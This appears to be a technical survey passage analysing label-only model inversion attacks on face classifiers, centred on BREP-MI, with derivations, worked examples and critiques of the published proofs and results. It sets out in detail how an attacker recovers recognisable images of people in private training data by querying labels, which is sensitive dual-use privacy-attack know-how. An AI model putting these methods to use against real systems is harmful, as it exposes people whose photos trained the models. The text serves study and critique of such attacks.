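In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) tested whether people also judge images far from the decision boundary to be more typical of their class. They ranked images of digits, clothing and everyday objects by how large a change it took to alter the label, and by four other measures, including the average confidence of several classifiers. Then 400 people judged over 100,000 images. Each saw nine random images from one class at a time and picked either the most or the least representative.

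The choices agreed with the rankings overall. For digits, 25% of the images that people chose as worst came from the tenth of images closest to the boundary, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. When 50 people judged identical sets of nine, they agreed on the worst image 80% of the time and on the best 27% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Moving away from the boundary may therefore be more useful for avoiding a poor likeness than for finding the best one.

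Distance and confidence disagree in some cases. Classifiers were extremely confident about handwritten ones, yet a small change could turn a one into another digit. Some clothing images labelled "shirt" looked like dresses or shorts. The classifiers were confident about these images, apparently because they had memorised them, but the images lay close to the boundary. In such cases, distance is a better guide than confidence to what is typical. However, Carlini and colleagues also found groups of unusual examples that scored high on distance or confidence, including every "1" with serifs in the digit collection.

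That study used only real images, so it could not test synthetic inputs that lie farther from the decision boundary than any real example. Nguyen and colleagues studied faces that their generator had made for particular identities. They used a separate, publicly available face-recognition model to convert each face into 128 numbers. For each identity, they found the centre of the cluster and called the nearest 70% of faces easy and the rest hard. The easy faces looked like versions of one person, while the hard ones varied widely. Across 500,000 generated images, the target model tended to assign high probabilities to easy faces and low ones to hard faces.

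A different network measured the similarity, so this agreement does not depend on the target model alone. It still does not fully establish the assumption behind the attack, because the clusters consist of generated faces rather than private photographs, and the generator had learned from the target model's labels. Nguyen and colleagues also compared similarity with probability, not with distance from the boundary.

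### Why a broad neighbourhood beats a sharp peak

In the main CelebA experiment, BREP-MI reached 75.67% attack accuracy. Of the two white-box attacks, GMI, from *The Secret Revealer*, reached 32%, and KED-MI, from *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, reached 82%. Kahla and colleagues suggest that GMI raises the score of one point without considering the points around it, so it can get stuck on a sharp peak that does not represent the class. BREP-MI and KED-MI both search for a whole neighbourhood with high scores.

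Suppose one latent point has a margin of 12 that falls to zero within a distance of 0.2, while another has a margin of 8 that falls to zero only at a distance of 4. An attacker who compares scores picks the first point. BREP-MI, which uses only labels, starts with a sphere of radius 2. Every point on the sphere around the first point would lose the label, while every point on the sphere around the second would keep it, so the label-only attacker picks the second.

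The broad region gives a better likeness, plausibly because an accurate classifier must assign the same name to all of a person's photographs, which differ in pose, lighting and expression. What it learned about the person should therefore hold under moderate changes to the image. A narrow peak is more likely to be an accident of one network's training, so a second network, such as the evaluation classifier, would not be expected to share it.

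The comparison between GMI and BREP-MI is fairly well controlled because both used the same generator, although their objectives and search procedures differ. KED-MI's result is harder to interpret because KED-MI uses the target model to train its generator, which could account for much of its advantage.

Peng and colleagues tested neighbourhoods more directly by changing one part of an existing attack. At each step of the white-box attack PPA, they replaced the gradient at the current image with an average over 50 altered copies. For random noise $\delta$ and loss $L$,

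$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\nabla L(x+\delta)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x+\delta)\big],$$

so following the averaged gradient is the same as improving the average score of the neighbourhood. Narrow peaks contribute little to that average.

Noise raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points across six combinations of target model and private data. Small crops, flips and rotations raised it by 5.2 to 12.7 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that noise helps less because target models rarely train on noisy images and become less confident about them. A neighbourhood is therefore most useful when it consists of plausible variations. This supports BREP-MI's choice to sample around a latent vector rather than around pixels.

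Their geometric explanation for the improvement is that averaging cancels the parts of the gradient that point away from the images the generator can make and preserves the parts that agree across copies. They also found that during an ordinary attack, the target model's confidence rose steadily while the share of the gradient pointing along face-like changes stayed low. Rising confidence is therefore weak evidence that the face is improving.

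To test whether this geometry affects vulnerability, Peng and colleagues retrained a face classifier so that its gradients pointed more towards changes that a separate image model could generate. As the alignment score rose from 0.18 to 0.34, attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%. The increase in attack accuracy is small, but less accurate classifiers usually leak less, so it is some evidence that alignment increases vulnerability. With still more alignment, the classifier's accuracy fell to 91.8% and attack accuracy to 69.7%.

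### The conditions for a good likeness

Large margins on the training data are not enough to produce recognisable images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes face classifiers trained on shuffled labels, so that the photographs under one label no longer showed one person. The networks memorised over 99% of the training labels, but white-box inversion failed because the photographs under each label had no typical appearance to recover. The distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training image of the target class, measured with a face-recognition network, rose from about 0.77 to 1.25.

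A shared appearance is not sufficient either. The same researchers also trained ten face classifiers with correct labels and gave half of them an extra objective that rewarded using patterns too faint for people to see. White-box attack accuracy was 84% without this objective and 6.5% with it. The classifiers trained with the extra objective could still tell people apart, but they did so partly by features that do not make a face recognisable.

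The centre argument therefore describes a tendency. An input far from the boundary in most directions is likely to look typical if the class has a common appearance, if the target model recognises it by visible features, and if the generator can produce it without leaving its usual range. An attacker can choose a good generator but cannot check the other two conditions from labels alone.

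## Estimating a direction away from the boundary from labels alone

After the first match, the attacker has a latent vector $z$ whose image gets the target label but is probably a poor likeness. The label usually stays the same after a small step from $z$, so small steps rarely show which way to move. BREP-MI therefore queries points all around $z$ at a larger, fixed distance $R$, notes which ones lose the target label, and moves $z$ away from those.

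### Averaging the directions that lose the label

One estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw $N$ random directions, each a vector $u_n$ of length 1. If the latent vector has $d$ numbers, the attacker can draw $d$ normally distributed numbers and divide the list by its length, which makes every direction equally likely.
2. For each direction, generate the image $G(z+Ru_n)$ and submit it to the target model.
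3. Mark the direction 0 if the image keeps the target label and −1 if it gets any other label.
4. Multiply each direction by its mark and average the results.

If $\Phi$ is the mark, the estimate is

$$\hat{g}(z,R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi(z+Ru_n)\,u_n.$$

The minus sign reverses the directions in which the label changed, so the average points away from them. If the label doesn't change at any point, the average is zero and the search enlarges the sphere.

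In a two-dimensional example, let $z$ be at the origin, let the margin at a point $(x,y)$ be $1+0.985x+0.174y$, and let $R$ be 2. The boundary is a straight line at a distance of 1 from $z$, and the margin rises fastest in a direction 10 degrees north of east. The example uses eight evenly spaced directions instead of random ones.

| Direction | Margin at the queried point | Label | Contribution to the sum |
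|---|---|---|---|
| East | 2.97 | kept | 0 |
| North-east | 2.64 | kept | 0 |
| North | 1.35 | kept | 0 |
| North-west | −0.15 | lost | (0.71, −0.71) |
| West | −0.97 | lost | (1, 0) |
| South-west | −0.64 | lost | (0.71, 0.71) |
| South | 0.65 | kept | 0 |
| South-east | 2.15 | kept | 0 |

The contributions add up to (2.41, 0), and dividing by eight gives an estimate of (0.30, 0), which points due east, 10 degrees from the true direction. The attacker sees only the labels, so the barely lost north-west point counts as much as the clearly lost western one.

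The length of the average can't exceed the share of points that lost the label, which is three eighths here. BREP-MI's update multiplies this average by a step size without first rescaling it to length 1, so the move is small when few points on the sphere lose the label.

### Two classes and a flat boundary

In the example, the north-west and south-west contributions cancelled in the north-south direction. The same cancellation makes the estimate correct on average for a two-class linear model in any number of dimensions.

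Treat the margin as a function of the latent vector, and suppose it is linear with gradient $g$. Let $e$ be the unit vector along $g$, and let $\rho = M(z)/\lVert g\rVert$ be the distance from $z$ to the boundary. Then

$$M(z+Ru) = M(z) + R\,g\cdot u,$$

so a point loses the label exactly when $e\cdot u < -\rho/R$. The lost points form a cap on the side of the sphere nearest the boundary. Split each direction into a part along $e$ and a part $s$ at right angles to it:

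$$u = t\,e + s.$$

The mirror image $t\,e - s$ is as likely to be drawn as $u$ and has the same $t$, so it loses the label whenever $u$ does. The sideways parts therefore cancel on average. Every point that loses the label has a negative $t$, so multiplying it by its mark of −1 makes its component along $e$ positive. When $R > \rho$, the expected estimate is therefore a positive multiple of $e$, exactly parallel to the gradient. When $R < \rho$, the sphere does not reach the boundary and the estimate is zero.

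The theorem that Kahla and colleagues prove for linear models is weaker. Apart from constants, it states that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the gradient is at least

$$1 - O\!\left(\frac{(d-1)^2\rho^2}{R^2}\right),$$

which guarantees alignment only as $R$ grows without limit. In 100 dimensions, the guarantee is informative only once $R$ is on the order of 100 times the distance to the boundary. The constants and even the power of $R$ change between steps of the printed proof, so only this general form is reliable.

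The theorem is weak because its proof divides the sphere into a cap on each side and a band between them, and counts the band as a possible source of error. In the linear case, however, every point in the band keeps the label and adds nothing to the average, so the band shortens the expected estimate without changing its direction.

### Curved boundaries

For nonlinear models, Kahla and colleagues add a constant $L$ that limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. Their bound then has the form

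$$1 - O\!\left(\frac{(d-1)^2}{\lVert\nabla M(z)\rVert^2}\left(\frac{M(z)}{R} + LR\right)^{2}\right).$$

The first term in the inner bracket shrinks as the sphere grows and reaches farther past the boundary. The second term grows because a larger sphere includes places where the boundary curves away from the flat approximation given by the gradient at $z$. The bracket is smallest when $R=\sqrt{M(z)/L}$, so the best radius is larger for points deep inside the decision region and smaller for strongly curved boundaries.

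Kahla and colleagues also state formally that the cosine reaches 1 at a particular radius, but the bound does not imply this because the bracket is never zero when the margin and $L$ are both positive. The factor $(d-1)^2$ also makes the bound too loose to predict an actual angle in 100 dimensions. The bound is useful mainly for explaining why the sphere can be too small or too large.

In an extreme case, the decision region is a ball of radius 10 and $z$ is at a distance of 3 from its centre. On spheres around $z$ with radii below 7, every point has the target label. Between 7 and 13, some points have another label, and by symmetry the expected estimate points at the centre. Above 13, every point has another label, and the average of the marked directions is only noise.

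The CelebA results are consistent with this account. Of the 213 targets whose search reached a radius of 12.55, 80% had a correct reconstruction at that stage, compared with 70% of the 61 that reached 16.31. But Kahla and colleagues did not measure the angle between their estimates and the true gradient, though they owned the target models and could have computed that gradient. The larger spheres may also have taken the search outside the generator's usual range.

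### Several rivals at once

In the linear proof, the margin is a single linear function, which is exact with two classes. With more than two, the margin is the smallest of several linear functions, one for each rival class, and its gradient depends only on the rival with the highest score. The sphere, however, may cross the boundaries of several rivals.

Suppose two flat boundaries meet at right angles and $z$ is closer to one than the other. In 100 dimensions, if the boundaries are at distances of $0.1R$ and $0.2R$, the nearer one has about five times as much influence on the estimate. The estimate's expected direction then has a cosine of 0.98 with the direction away from the nearer boundary. As $R$ grows, the difference between the two distances matters less, and the estimate turns towards halfway between the directions away from the two boundaries. The cosine approaches 0.71 instead of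 1, so the theorem's limit fails for a linear classifier with as few as three classes.

This is not necessarily a problem for the attack, because moving directly away from one boundary can bring $z$ closer to another. A standard identity from gradient-free optimisation shows what the estimate follows instead. Let $S_R(z)$ be the share of the solid ball of radius $R$ around $z$ that receives the target label. Then

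$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}(z,R)] = \frac{R}{d}\,\nabla S_R(z).$$

When the ball shifts slightly, it gains a thin sliver on its leading side and loses one on its trailing side. The change in the share of images that keep the label therefore depends only on the labels at the surface, which are the ones the attacker samples. The identity holds for any number of classes and for curved boundaries, as long as the share changes smoothly. BREP-MI's estimate thus points towards neighbourhoods where more of the images keep the label, whether or not the margin rises in that direction.

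The estimate and the margin's gradient can even point in opposite directions. In the earlier one-dimensional example with rivals at −4 and 8, the decision region ran from −2 to 4, the class centre was at 1 and the margin peaked at 2. An attacker at 1.5 who followed the margin would move right. With $R=3$, the sphere around the attacker has only two points, −1.5, which keeps the label, and 4.5, which loses it. The estimate therefore points left, towards the class centre. The class centre was more typical than the margin's peak, so the attacker benefits from not following the gradient.

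BREP-MI also does not require the target model to have a usable gradient. Liu and Zhu found that PLG-MI, a white-box attack, got no usable gradient from palmprint classifiers whose numbers had been rounded to 8 bits. BREP-MI reached a strict success rate of 63% on an iris classifier that they had compressed to about 4.5 bits.

### How many queries a good direction takes

The results so far are for the average over infinitely many random directions, but BREP-MI normally uses 32, which is too few for the sideways parts to cancel fully.

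Suppose $z$ lies almost on a flat boundary, so that about half of the $N$ points lose the label. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has a typical component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction. The useful parts of the lost vectors average $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ and all add up:

$$\text{useful part of the sum} \approx \frac{N}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

The sideways parts have lengths close to 1 but point in random directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

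$$\text{sideways part of the sum} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{d}}.$$

Combining the two gives the cosine between the estimate and the true direction:

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi(d-1)/N}}.$$

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) gives a more general formula for marks of +1 and −1. For a flat boundary, it has $\pi/2$ in place of $\pi$ because points that keep the label also count. With marks of 0 and −1, BREP-MI therefore needs twice as many queries at a flat boundary for the same accuracy.

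The table shows the results of applying the formula for BREP-MI's marks to a latent vector of 100 numbers, a latent vector of 512 numbers (the length used by StyleGAN generators), and the raw pixels of a 64-by-64 colour image.

| Queries | 100 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 12,288 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
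| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

With the generator, the search needs fewer queries and its results are more realistic. Even 10,000 queries in raw pixels would give a less accurate direction than 100 queries in a 100-dimensional latent space. The first column applies to BREP-MI only if its latent vector, whose length is unreported, has 100 numbers.

A direction estimate with a cosine of 0.3 is about 72 degrees off, but it is still useful. A step of length 1 moves $z$ by 0.3 in the right direction, and the sideways movement does not bring it any closer to a flat boundary. Errors also cancel over successive steps. If the true direction stays the same, ten equal steps based on 32 queries each have a combined cosine of about 0.71, the same as a single estimate from 320 queries.

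Attackers must therefore choose between many rough steps and fewer accurate ones. Kahla and colleagues found that many rough steps worked slightly better with small query budgets, while larger values of $N$ worked better with large ones. Sampling more points per sphere also makes the attacker less likely to miss a nearby boundary.

Random samples can easily miss a nearby boundary in high dimensions, because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the boundary's normal. In 100 dimensions, a flat boundary whose distance from the centre is a fifth of the sphere's radius cuts off only about 2% of the surface, and 32 random queries all miss that region about half the time. So even if every sampled point on a sphere of radius 10 keeps the label, a boundary could be only 2 units from the centre. If exactly one query landed in the region, the estimate would point directly away from that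 point, and its cosine with the true direction away from the boundary would average about 0.24.

### HopSkipJump: the same average, taken on the boundary

BREP-MI's estimator derives from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), an attack that makes adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but the classifier returns a different label. Kahla and colleagues adapted the proof technique from that work.

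HopSkipJump starts with the original image and a second image that already gets the wrong label. A binary search along the line between them finds a point close to the boundary. The attacker queries random points around it, multiplies the direction to each by +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the results. After a step in the averaged direction, another binary search towards the original image returns to the boundary, usually at a point closer to the original. The attacker is looking for the boundary point nearest the original image, whereas in BREP-MI the attacker tries to move away from the boundary.

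Whether a smaller radius helps or hurts depends on the starting point. On the boundary the margin is zero, so the first term in the nonlinear bound disappears and only the curvature term remains. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate there aligns with the gradient as the radius shrinks to zero. An attacker deep inside a region cannot use a tiny sphere, because all its points would get the same label.

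In practice a binary search stops just short of the boundary, so a sphere that is too small falls mostly on one side. Chen and colleagues chose the radius to balance this error against the effect of curvature. They compared five radii, from a hundredth to a hundred times their recommended value, on a deep classifier of small colour photographs. Estimates made with the recommended radius had the highest average cosine with the true gradient. This is direct evidence that averaging labels can recover a gradient direction in a deep network, though only near the boundary and in pixel space.

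They also subtract the average mark from every mark before combining the directions. Suppose 30 of 32 points get +1 and the other two get −1. Without the subtraction, the 30 directions add a lot of random sideways movement and little information. Subtracting the average, 0.875, reduces their marks to 0.125 and changes the other two to −1.875. BREP-MI avoids most of this noise by giving no weight to points that keep the label. The subtraction would still help BREP-MI when many points lose the label. On a flat boundary, it would raise the cosine from 32 queries from 0.31 to about 0.41 without extra queries. When only 2% of points lose the label, the gain is negligible.

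HopSkipJump was much more efficient than the earlier Boundary Attack because it used every answer, whereas the Boundary Attack discards random steps that fail. After 1,000 queries against the same kind of photograph classifier, the median change to an image was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump also worked against a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient.

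Unreliable labels are a bigger problem. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels for handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022. One wrong label can make the binary search end at the wrong point. Wrong labels affect the averaging less. By their formula, 10% wrong labels on a flat boundary would require only 56% more queries for the same cosine. BREP-MI has no binary search, but it relies on spheres where all 32 labels match. With 5% of labels changed at random, about four out of five spheres that lie entirely inside the region would have at least one wrong label. A defence can also make labels too stable for this attack. *Robust Privacy* proposes doing this by smoothing the classifier so that nearby inputs get the same label.

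Khine, Li and colleagues use the same average in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They estimate the boundary's direction by averaging labels in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They then search along a curved path, because methods that assume a flat boundary fail where it bends sharply. They regard the small number of latent directions as a handicap, since the decoder may be unable to produce a wrongly labelled image close enough to the original, but for model inversion this restriction is an advantage.

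### Wang's method: stepping away from the nearest boundary point

Wang also moves images away from the boundary, but without a generator. Wang's aim is knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In the hardest version of the task, the teacher returns only labels and its training images are unavailable, so Wang makes artificial images from random noise.

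For each noise image, the method draws other noise images that the teacher labels differently and uses binary search to find the boundary between them. It then searches along the boundary for the point nearest the original noise image, using an average of marked random directions much like HopSkipJump's. Finally, it estimates the boundary's direction at that point and moves the image the opposite way, deeper into its own class. Wang repeated this 40 times per image for digits and clothing and 100 times for colour photographs. Each search for a nearest point could use up to 5,000 queries.

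Wang's method locates the nearest boundary point and tries to increase the distance to the boundary in that direction. BREP-MI's random directions can miss that point, but its estimates take much less computation.

The published pictures of handwritten digits begin as noise and gradually develop sharp edges and recognisable shapes. Wang generated 8,000 such images per class and trained students on them. The table compares those students with their teachers and with students of the same design trained on real images. Augmentation means adding copies that are shifted, flipped or, for the photographs, rotated.

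| Images | Teacher | Student, real images | Student, artificial images | Artificial images, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.33% | 99.11% | 96.54% | 94.20% |
| Clothing | 91.63% | 90.21% | 72.31% | 67.24% |
| Small colour photographs | 79.30% | 77.28% | 59.46% | 37.58% |

For the photographs, a student trained on unmodified noise reached only 13.53%, so moving away from the boundary added information about the classes. However, student accuracy does not measure how closely the images resemble those classes, because an image can help a student learn where the teacher changes its label without looking like anything to a person. The results are also weakest for the most complicated images. The recognisable digits show that a generator is not always necessary for simple pictures, but they give little reason to expect that an attacker could recover a face the same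 way.

### Classification images in the study of perception

Researchers who study human perception face a similar problem, because a person's answer to "Did you see the target?" is also a label without a score. They solve it with nearly the same calculation. As *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* explains, the experimenter adds random noise to each stimulus, averages the noise separately for the trials that drew each response, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, called a classification image, shows which parts of the stimulus influenced the person's decision. Ahumada first used this method.

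The link to HopSkipJump is exact. Let $b_n$ be 1 for one response and 0 for the other, let $\bar{b}$ be the share of ones, and let $\bar{u}_1$ and $\bar{u}_0$ be the average noise for each response. Then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(b_n-\bar{b})\,u_n = N\,\bar{b}(1-\bar{b})\,(\bar{u}_1-\bar{u}_0).$$

Up to a constant factor, the left side is HopSkipJump's estimate with the average mark subtracted, and the right side is the classification image. BREP-MI uses only one of the two averages, the one from the points that lost the label.

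The guarantees are also similar. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* notes that a classification image gives an unbiased estimate of what the observer is looking for if the observer applies a fixed linear template, which means taking a weighted sum of the stimulus. If the observer does something more complicated, the image may be distorted.

Vision scientists have also moved from raw noise to generators, for much the same reason as attackers. Pure noise typically required thousands of trials per person. Adding the noise to a blurred face reduced this to several hundred, but the results were still blurry. In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) showed each participant 300 faces generated by StyleGAN2. One group sorted them into trustworthy, untrustworthy or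 neither, and another into masculine, feminine or neither. For each person, the researchers subtracted the average latent description of one category from that of its opposite to get a direction in latent space. They then moved in that direction from the person's average "neither" face, producing photorealistic faces in which the trait grew stronger.

The results depended on what the category meant to each person. The latent descriptions correlated between participants at about 0.83 for masculine and feminine faces, compared with about 0.54 for trustworthy and untrustworthy ones. These figures are rough because the analysis included only ten participants. The most extreme trustworthy faces had broad, toothy smiles, although participants had sorted only neutral faces. Following an estimated direction far enough can therefore exaggerate features that were barely present in the images used to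 estimate it. Albohn and colleagues computed each direction once and extrapolated along it, whereas BREP-MI takes a new sample after every move.

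## The complete search: moving, enlarging the sphere and stopping

BREP-MI uses each sphere around the latent vector $z$ to estimate a direction and to test how far from $z$ the classifier still predicts the target label. A sphere passes if all its sampled points get the target label, and the search continues until no larger sphere passes.

### One round of the loop

The attacker starts from the first match, with a sphere of radius $R=2$. Each round has four steps:

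1. Draw 32 random points on the sphere of radius $R$ around $z$ and submit their images.
2. If all 32 get the target label, record $z$ as the best point so far, multiply $R$ by 1.3 and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, average the marked directions to get the estimate $\hat{g}(z,R)$ and compute a new point, $z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,\hat{g}(z,R)$, where $\alpha=\min(R/3,\,3)$.
4. Submit the image of $z_{\text{new}}$. Move there if it has the target label, stay at $z$ if it does not, and go back to step 1.

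The search stops after 1,000 failed rounds at one radius and returns the last recorded point. The limit of 1,000 comes from Kahla and colleagues' list of settings. Their printed pseudocode resets a counter after each success but never increases it, so a program that followed it literally would never stop.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Initial radius | 2 | How much room a point needs before the search first records it |
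| Growth factor | 1.3 | How much harder each new test is than the last |
| Points per sphere | 32 | The accuracy of the direction and the strictness of the test |
| Step size | $R/3$, at most 3 | How far $z$ moves |
| Limit on failed rounds | 1,000 | How long the search keeps trying at one radius |

The number of points affects both the direction and the test. Larger values worked better when the attacker could make many queries, but that result does not show whether the better directions or the stricter tests were responsible.

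Moves are much shorter than the step size $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ multiplies an average of directions. In 100 dimensions, the average of 32 random directions has a length of about 0.18, so even if every point loses the label, $z$ moves by about 6% of the radius. If only one point loses it, $z$ moves by $R/96$, or about 1%. Above a radius of 9, the cap of 3 on $\alpha$ makes the moves an even smaller fraction of the radius.

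Step 4 protects against moves in a bad direction. Suppose the decision region is a corridor 1 unit wide, $z$ is 0.1 from the left wall, and the attacker draws four points at a radius of 2. Three happen to lie far to the right, beyond the other wall, and the fourth lies along the corridor. The average would move $z$ almost half a unit to the left, through the nearer wall. The new point no longer has the target label, so the attacker keeps the old one and draws again. The attacker checks only the new point, not the path to it, so $z$ can still jump across a thin strip of another class.

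Kahla and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and kept the values that worked best. A real attacker has no evaluation classifier to tune with, so they would have to use the published values or train a classifier to tune the settings on.

### A search by hand in two dimensions

In this example, the decision region is a square from −3 to 3 on both axes. Its class centre is at (0, 0), and the largest circle that fits inside it has radius 3. The search starts at (1.20, 0.50). Each round uses four points, either in the compass directions or along the diagonals, to keep the arithmetic short. The initial radius, growth factor and step size are the published ones.

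| Round | Radius | $z$ | Points drawn | Points that lose the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1.20, 0.50) | Compass | East | Move to (1.03, 0.50) |
| 2 | 2 | (1.03, 0.50) | Compass | East | Move to (0.87, 0.50) |
| 3 | 2 | (0.87, 0.50) | Compass | None | Record $z$, enlarge |
| 4 | 2.6 | (0.87, 0.50) | Compass | East, north | Move to (0.65, 0.28) |
| 5 | 2.6 | (0.65, 0.28) | Diagonal | None | Record $z$, enlarge |
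| 6 | 3.38 | (0.65, 0.28) | Compass | East, north, south | Move to (0.37, 0.28) |
| 7 | 3.38 | (0.37, 0.28) | Diagonal | None | Record $z$, enlarge |
| 8 | 4.39 | (0.37, 0.28) | Diagonal | All but south-west | Move to (0.11, 0.02) |
| 9 onwards | 4.39 | (0.11, 0.02) | Either | All four | No move |

In round 1, the eastern point is at 3.20, just outside the square. The average of the four marked directions is (−0.25, 0), and multiplying it by a step size of 2/3 moves $z$ 0.17 to the west. In round 6, the directions for the northern and southern points cancel, so $z$ moves only west. From round 9 onwards, all four directions cancel, and the search repeats the same failure until it reaches the limit.

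The output is (0.37, 0.28), the point recorded in round 7. It is 0.46 from the class centre, while the starting point was 1.30 away. The search moved closer in round 8, to within 0.11, but the attacker discards that position because no sphere around it passed.

The recorded radii are less reliable than the recorded points. In round 5, the circle extended 0.25 beyond the eastern edge, but none of the four points fell there. In round 7, a circle of radius 3.38 passed even though the square cannot hold a circle with a radius greater than 3.

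### What it means for a sphere to fit

The published search uses 32 points instead of four, but the same error can occur. If a share $q$ of the sphere lies outside the decision region, the chance that all $N$ points still keep the label is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that a single passed test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/32} \approx 0.09.$$

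About 9% of the sphere may therefore lie outside the target class even though all 32 sampled points passed. In 100 dimensions, a flat boundary only $0.13R$ from $z$ would cut off that much. Kahla and colleagues describe the point with the largest passing sphere as the farthest from the boundary, but the test cannot establish that.

Drawing more points tightens this limit slowly. *Robust Privacy* uses 1,000 or 5,000 noisy copies of an input to certify, at 99% confidence, that a smoothed classifier's label stays the same within some radius. If the evidence is too weak, the method gives no radius. If a BREP-MI attacker used 5,000 points per sphere and all of them passed, then at 95% confidence at most 0.06% of the sphere would lie outside the target class, but a flat boundary could still be as close as $0.32R$. This increase of about 156 times in the number of queries would make the guaranteed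 distance about 2.4 times as large.

The 95% figure also assumes a single test, but BREP-MI allows up to 1,000 rounds at each radius, and one success is enough. The next table shows how often a sphere passes at least once if $z$ stays in the same place.

| Share of sphere outside | Passes one test | Passes within 100 tests | Passes within 1,000 tests | Distance of a flat boundary that cuts off this share |
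|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | $0.16R$ |
| 9% | 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | $0.13R$ |
| 15% | 0.6% | 42% | 99.6% | $0.10R$ |
| 20% | 0.08% | 8% | 55% | $0.08R$ |
| 30% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | $0.05R$ |

A sphere with a fifth of its surface outside the target class almost never passes a given test, but is more likely than not to pass at least once in 1,000 tests. At 95% confidence, up to 9% of the surface could lie outside the class if the attacker runs one test, and up to 27% if the attacker runs 1,000. The smallest possible distance from the sphere's center to a flat boundary falls accordingly from $0.13R$ to $0.06R$.

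In practice $z$ moves between tests, which helps when there is only one boundary nearby. A rough calculation for a single flat boundary gives about eight failed rounds between one radius and the next, regardless of the number of latent dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the boundary is typically about $0.16R$ away when the sphere passes. Repeated tests are a bigger problem when boundaries surround $z$, because moving away from one brings it closer to another. The search stays roughly in place and draws new points until a set passes by chance, as in the square.

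### How 300 identities progressed

In the main CelebA experiment, Kahla and colleagues recorded how many of the 300 target identities passed at each radius, and how many of the resulting images the evaluation classifier assigned to the right person. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Radius | Identities that reached it | Correct | Attack accuracy | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
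| 2.00 | 300 | 69 | 23.00% | 37 |
| 2.60 | 300 | 91 | 30.33% | 63 |
| 3.38 | 300 | 135 | 45.00% | 103 |
| 4.39 | 300 | 168 | 56.00% | 157 |
| 5.71 | 300 | 191 | 63.67% | 231 |
| 7.43 | 300 | 215 | 71.67% | 336 |
| 9.65 | 291 | 226 | 77.66% | 503 |
| 12.55 | 213 | 171 | 80.28% | 747 |
| 16.31 | 61 | 43 | 70.49% | 940 |
| 21.21 | 5 | 3 | 60.00% | 1,122 |
| 27.57 | 2 | 1 | 50.00% | 694 |
| 35.84 | 1 | 0 | 0.00% | 877 |

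One identity reached a radius of 7.43 after 53 rounds, while another took 1,721. On average, each enlargement also took more rounds than the last. Going from 2.00 to 2.60 took 26, and going from 5.71 to 7.43 took 106. With a single flat boundary, each enlargement would have taken only about eight rounds, so the extra rounds suggest that most points had boundaries on several sides. This is consistent with the regions being at least partly enclosed, which the argument for looking at their centres requires.

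Every row up to radius 7.43 covers the same 300 people, so the rise from 23.00% to 71.67% is a real improvement, with 146 more people correct. It is the best evidence that larger passing spheres lead to better likenesses, even though the radii overstate the distance to the boundary.

From radius 9.65 onwards, each row leaves out the people whose searches had already stopped, so comparing rows can be misleading. No single search can reach a larger radius in fewer rounds than a smaller one, but the average in the last column falls from 1,122 rounds at radius 21.21 to 694 at radius 27.57 because three more people are left out.

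Some of the later increase in accuracy is still real. Of the 291 people who reached 9.65, at most 215 had been correct at 7.43 and 226 were correct at 9.65, so accuracy for this group rose from at most 73.9% to 77.7%.

The same conclusion does not follow from the peak of 80.28% at radius 12.55. Between 9.65 and 12.55, 78 people dropped out. If 55 of them had correct images, then the 213 who continued already had 171 correct images at 9.65, and enlarging the sphere produced no net gain. The later fall is equally ambiguous. Of the 61 people who reached 16.31, 43 had correct images, but the published figures do not show how many of those 61 had correct images at 12.55. The fall may only reflect that people with unusually large decision regions are harder to reconstruct. The last three rows each cover five people or fewer, too few to support any trend.

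### The stopping problem

Kahla and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall in all their experiments. In the first version of their paper, from March 2022, they attributed the fall to errors in the directions estimated on large spheres. In the final version, they instead suggest that the search overfits to the target model, picking up meaningless features that raise the model's score without making the image look more like the person. They argue that the estimated directions must still have been improving the score, because the loss kept decreasing as the radius grew.

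The decreasing loss is good evidence against the first explanation, but it does not prove the second, because overfitting, latent vectors outside the generator's normal range and the changing group of people could all contribute. Accuracy also fell when Kahla and colleagues increased the query budget beyond a certain point. If they scored every budget on all the targets, the changing group cannot explain that fall.

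If overfitting is the cause, even confidence scores would not tell an attacker when to stop, because the target's score would keep rising while the likeness got worse. An attacker who sees only labels knows even less, because the image has the target label throughout and the only visible sign of progress, the radius, also keeps growing. To detect when the likeness starts to get worse, the attacker would need real photographs of the person or an evaluation classifier, and has neither.

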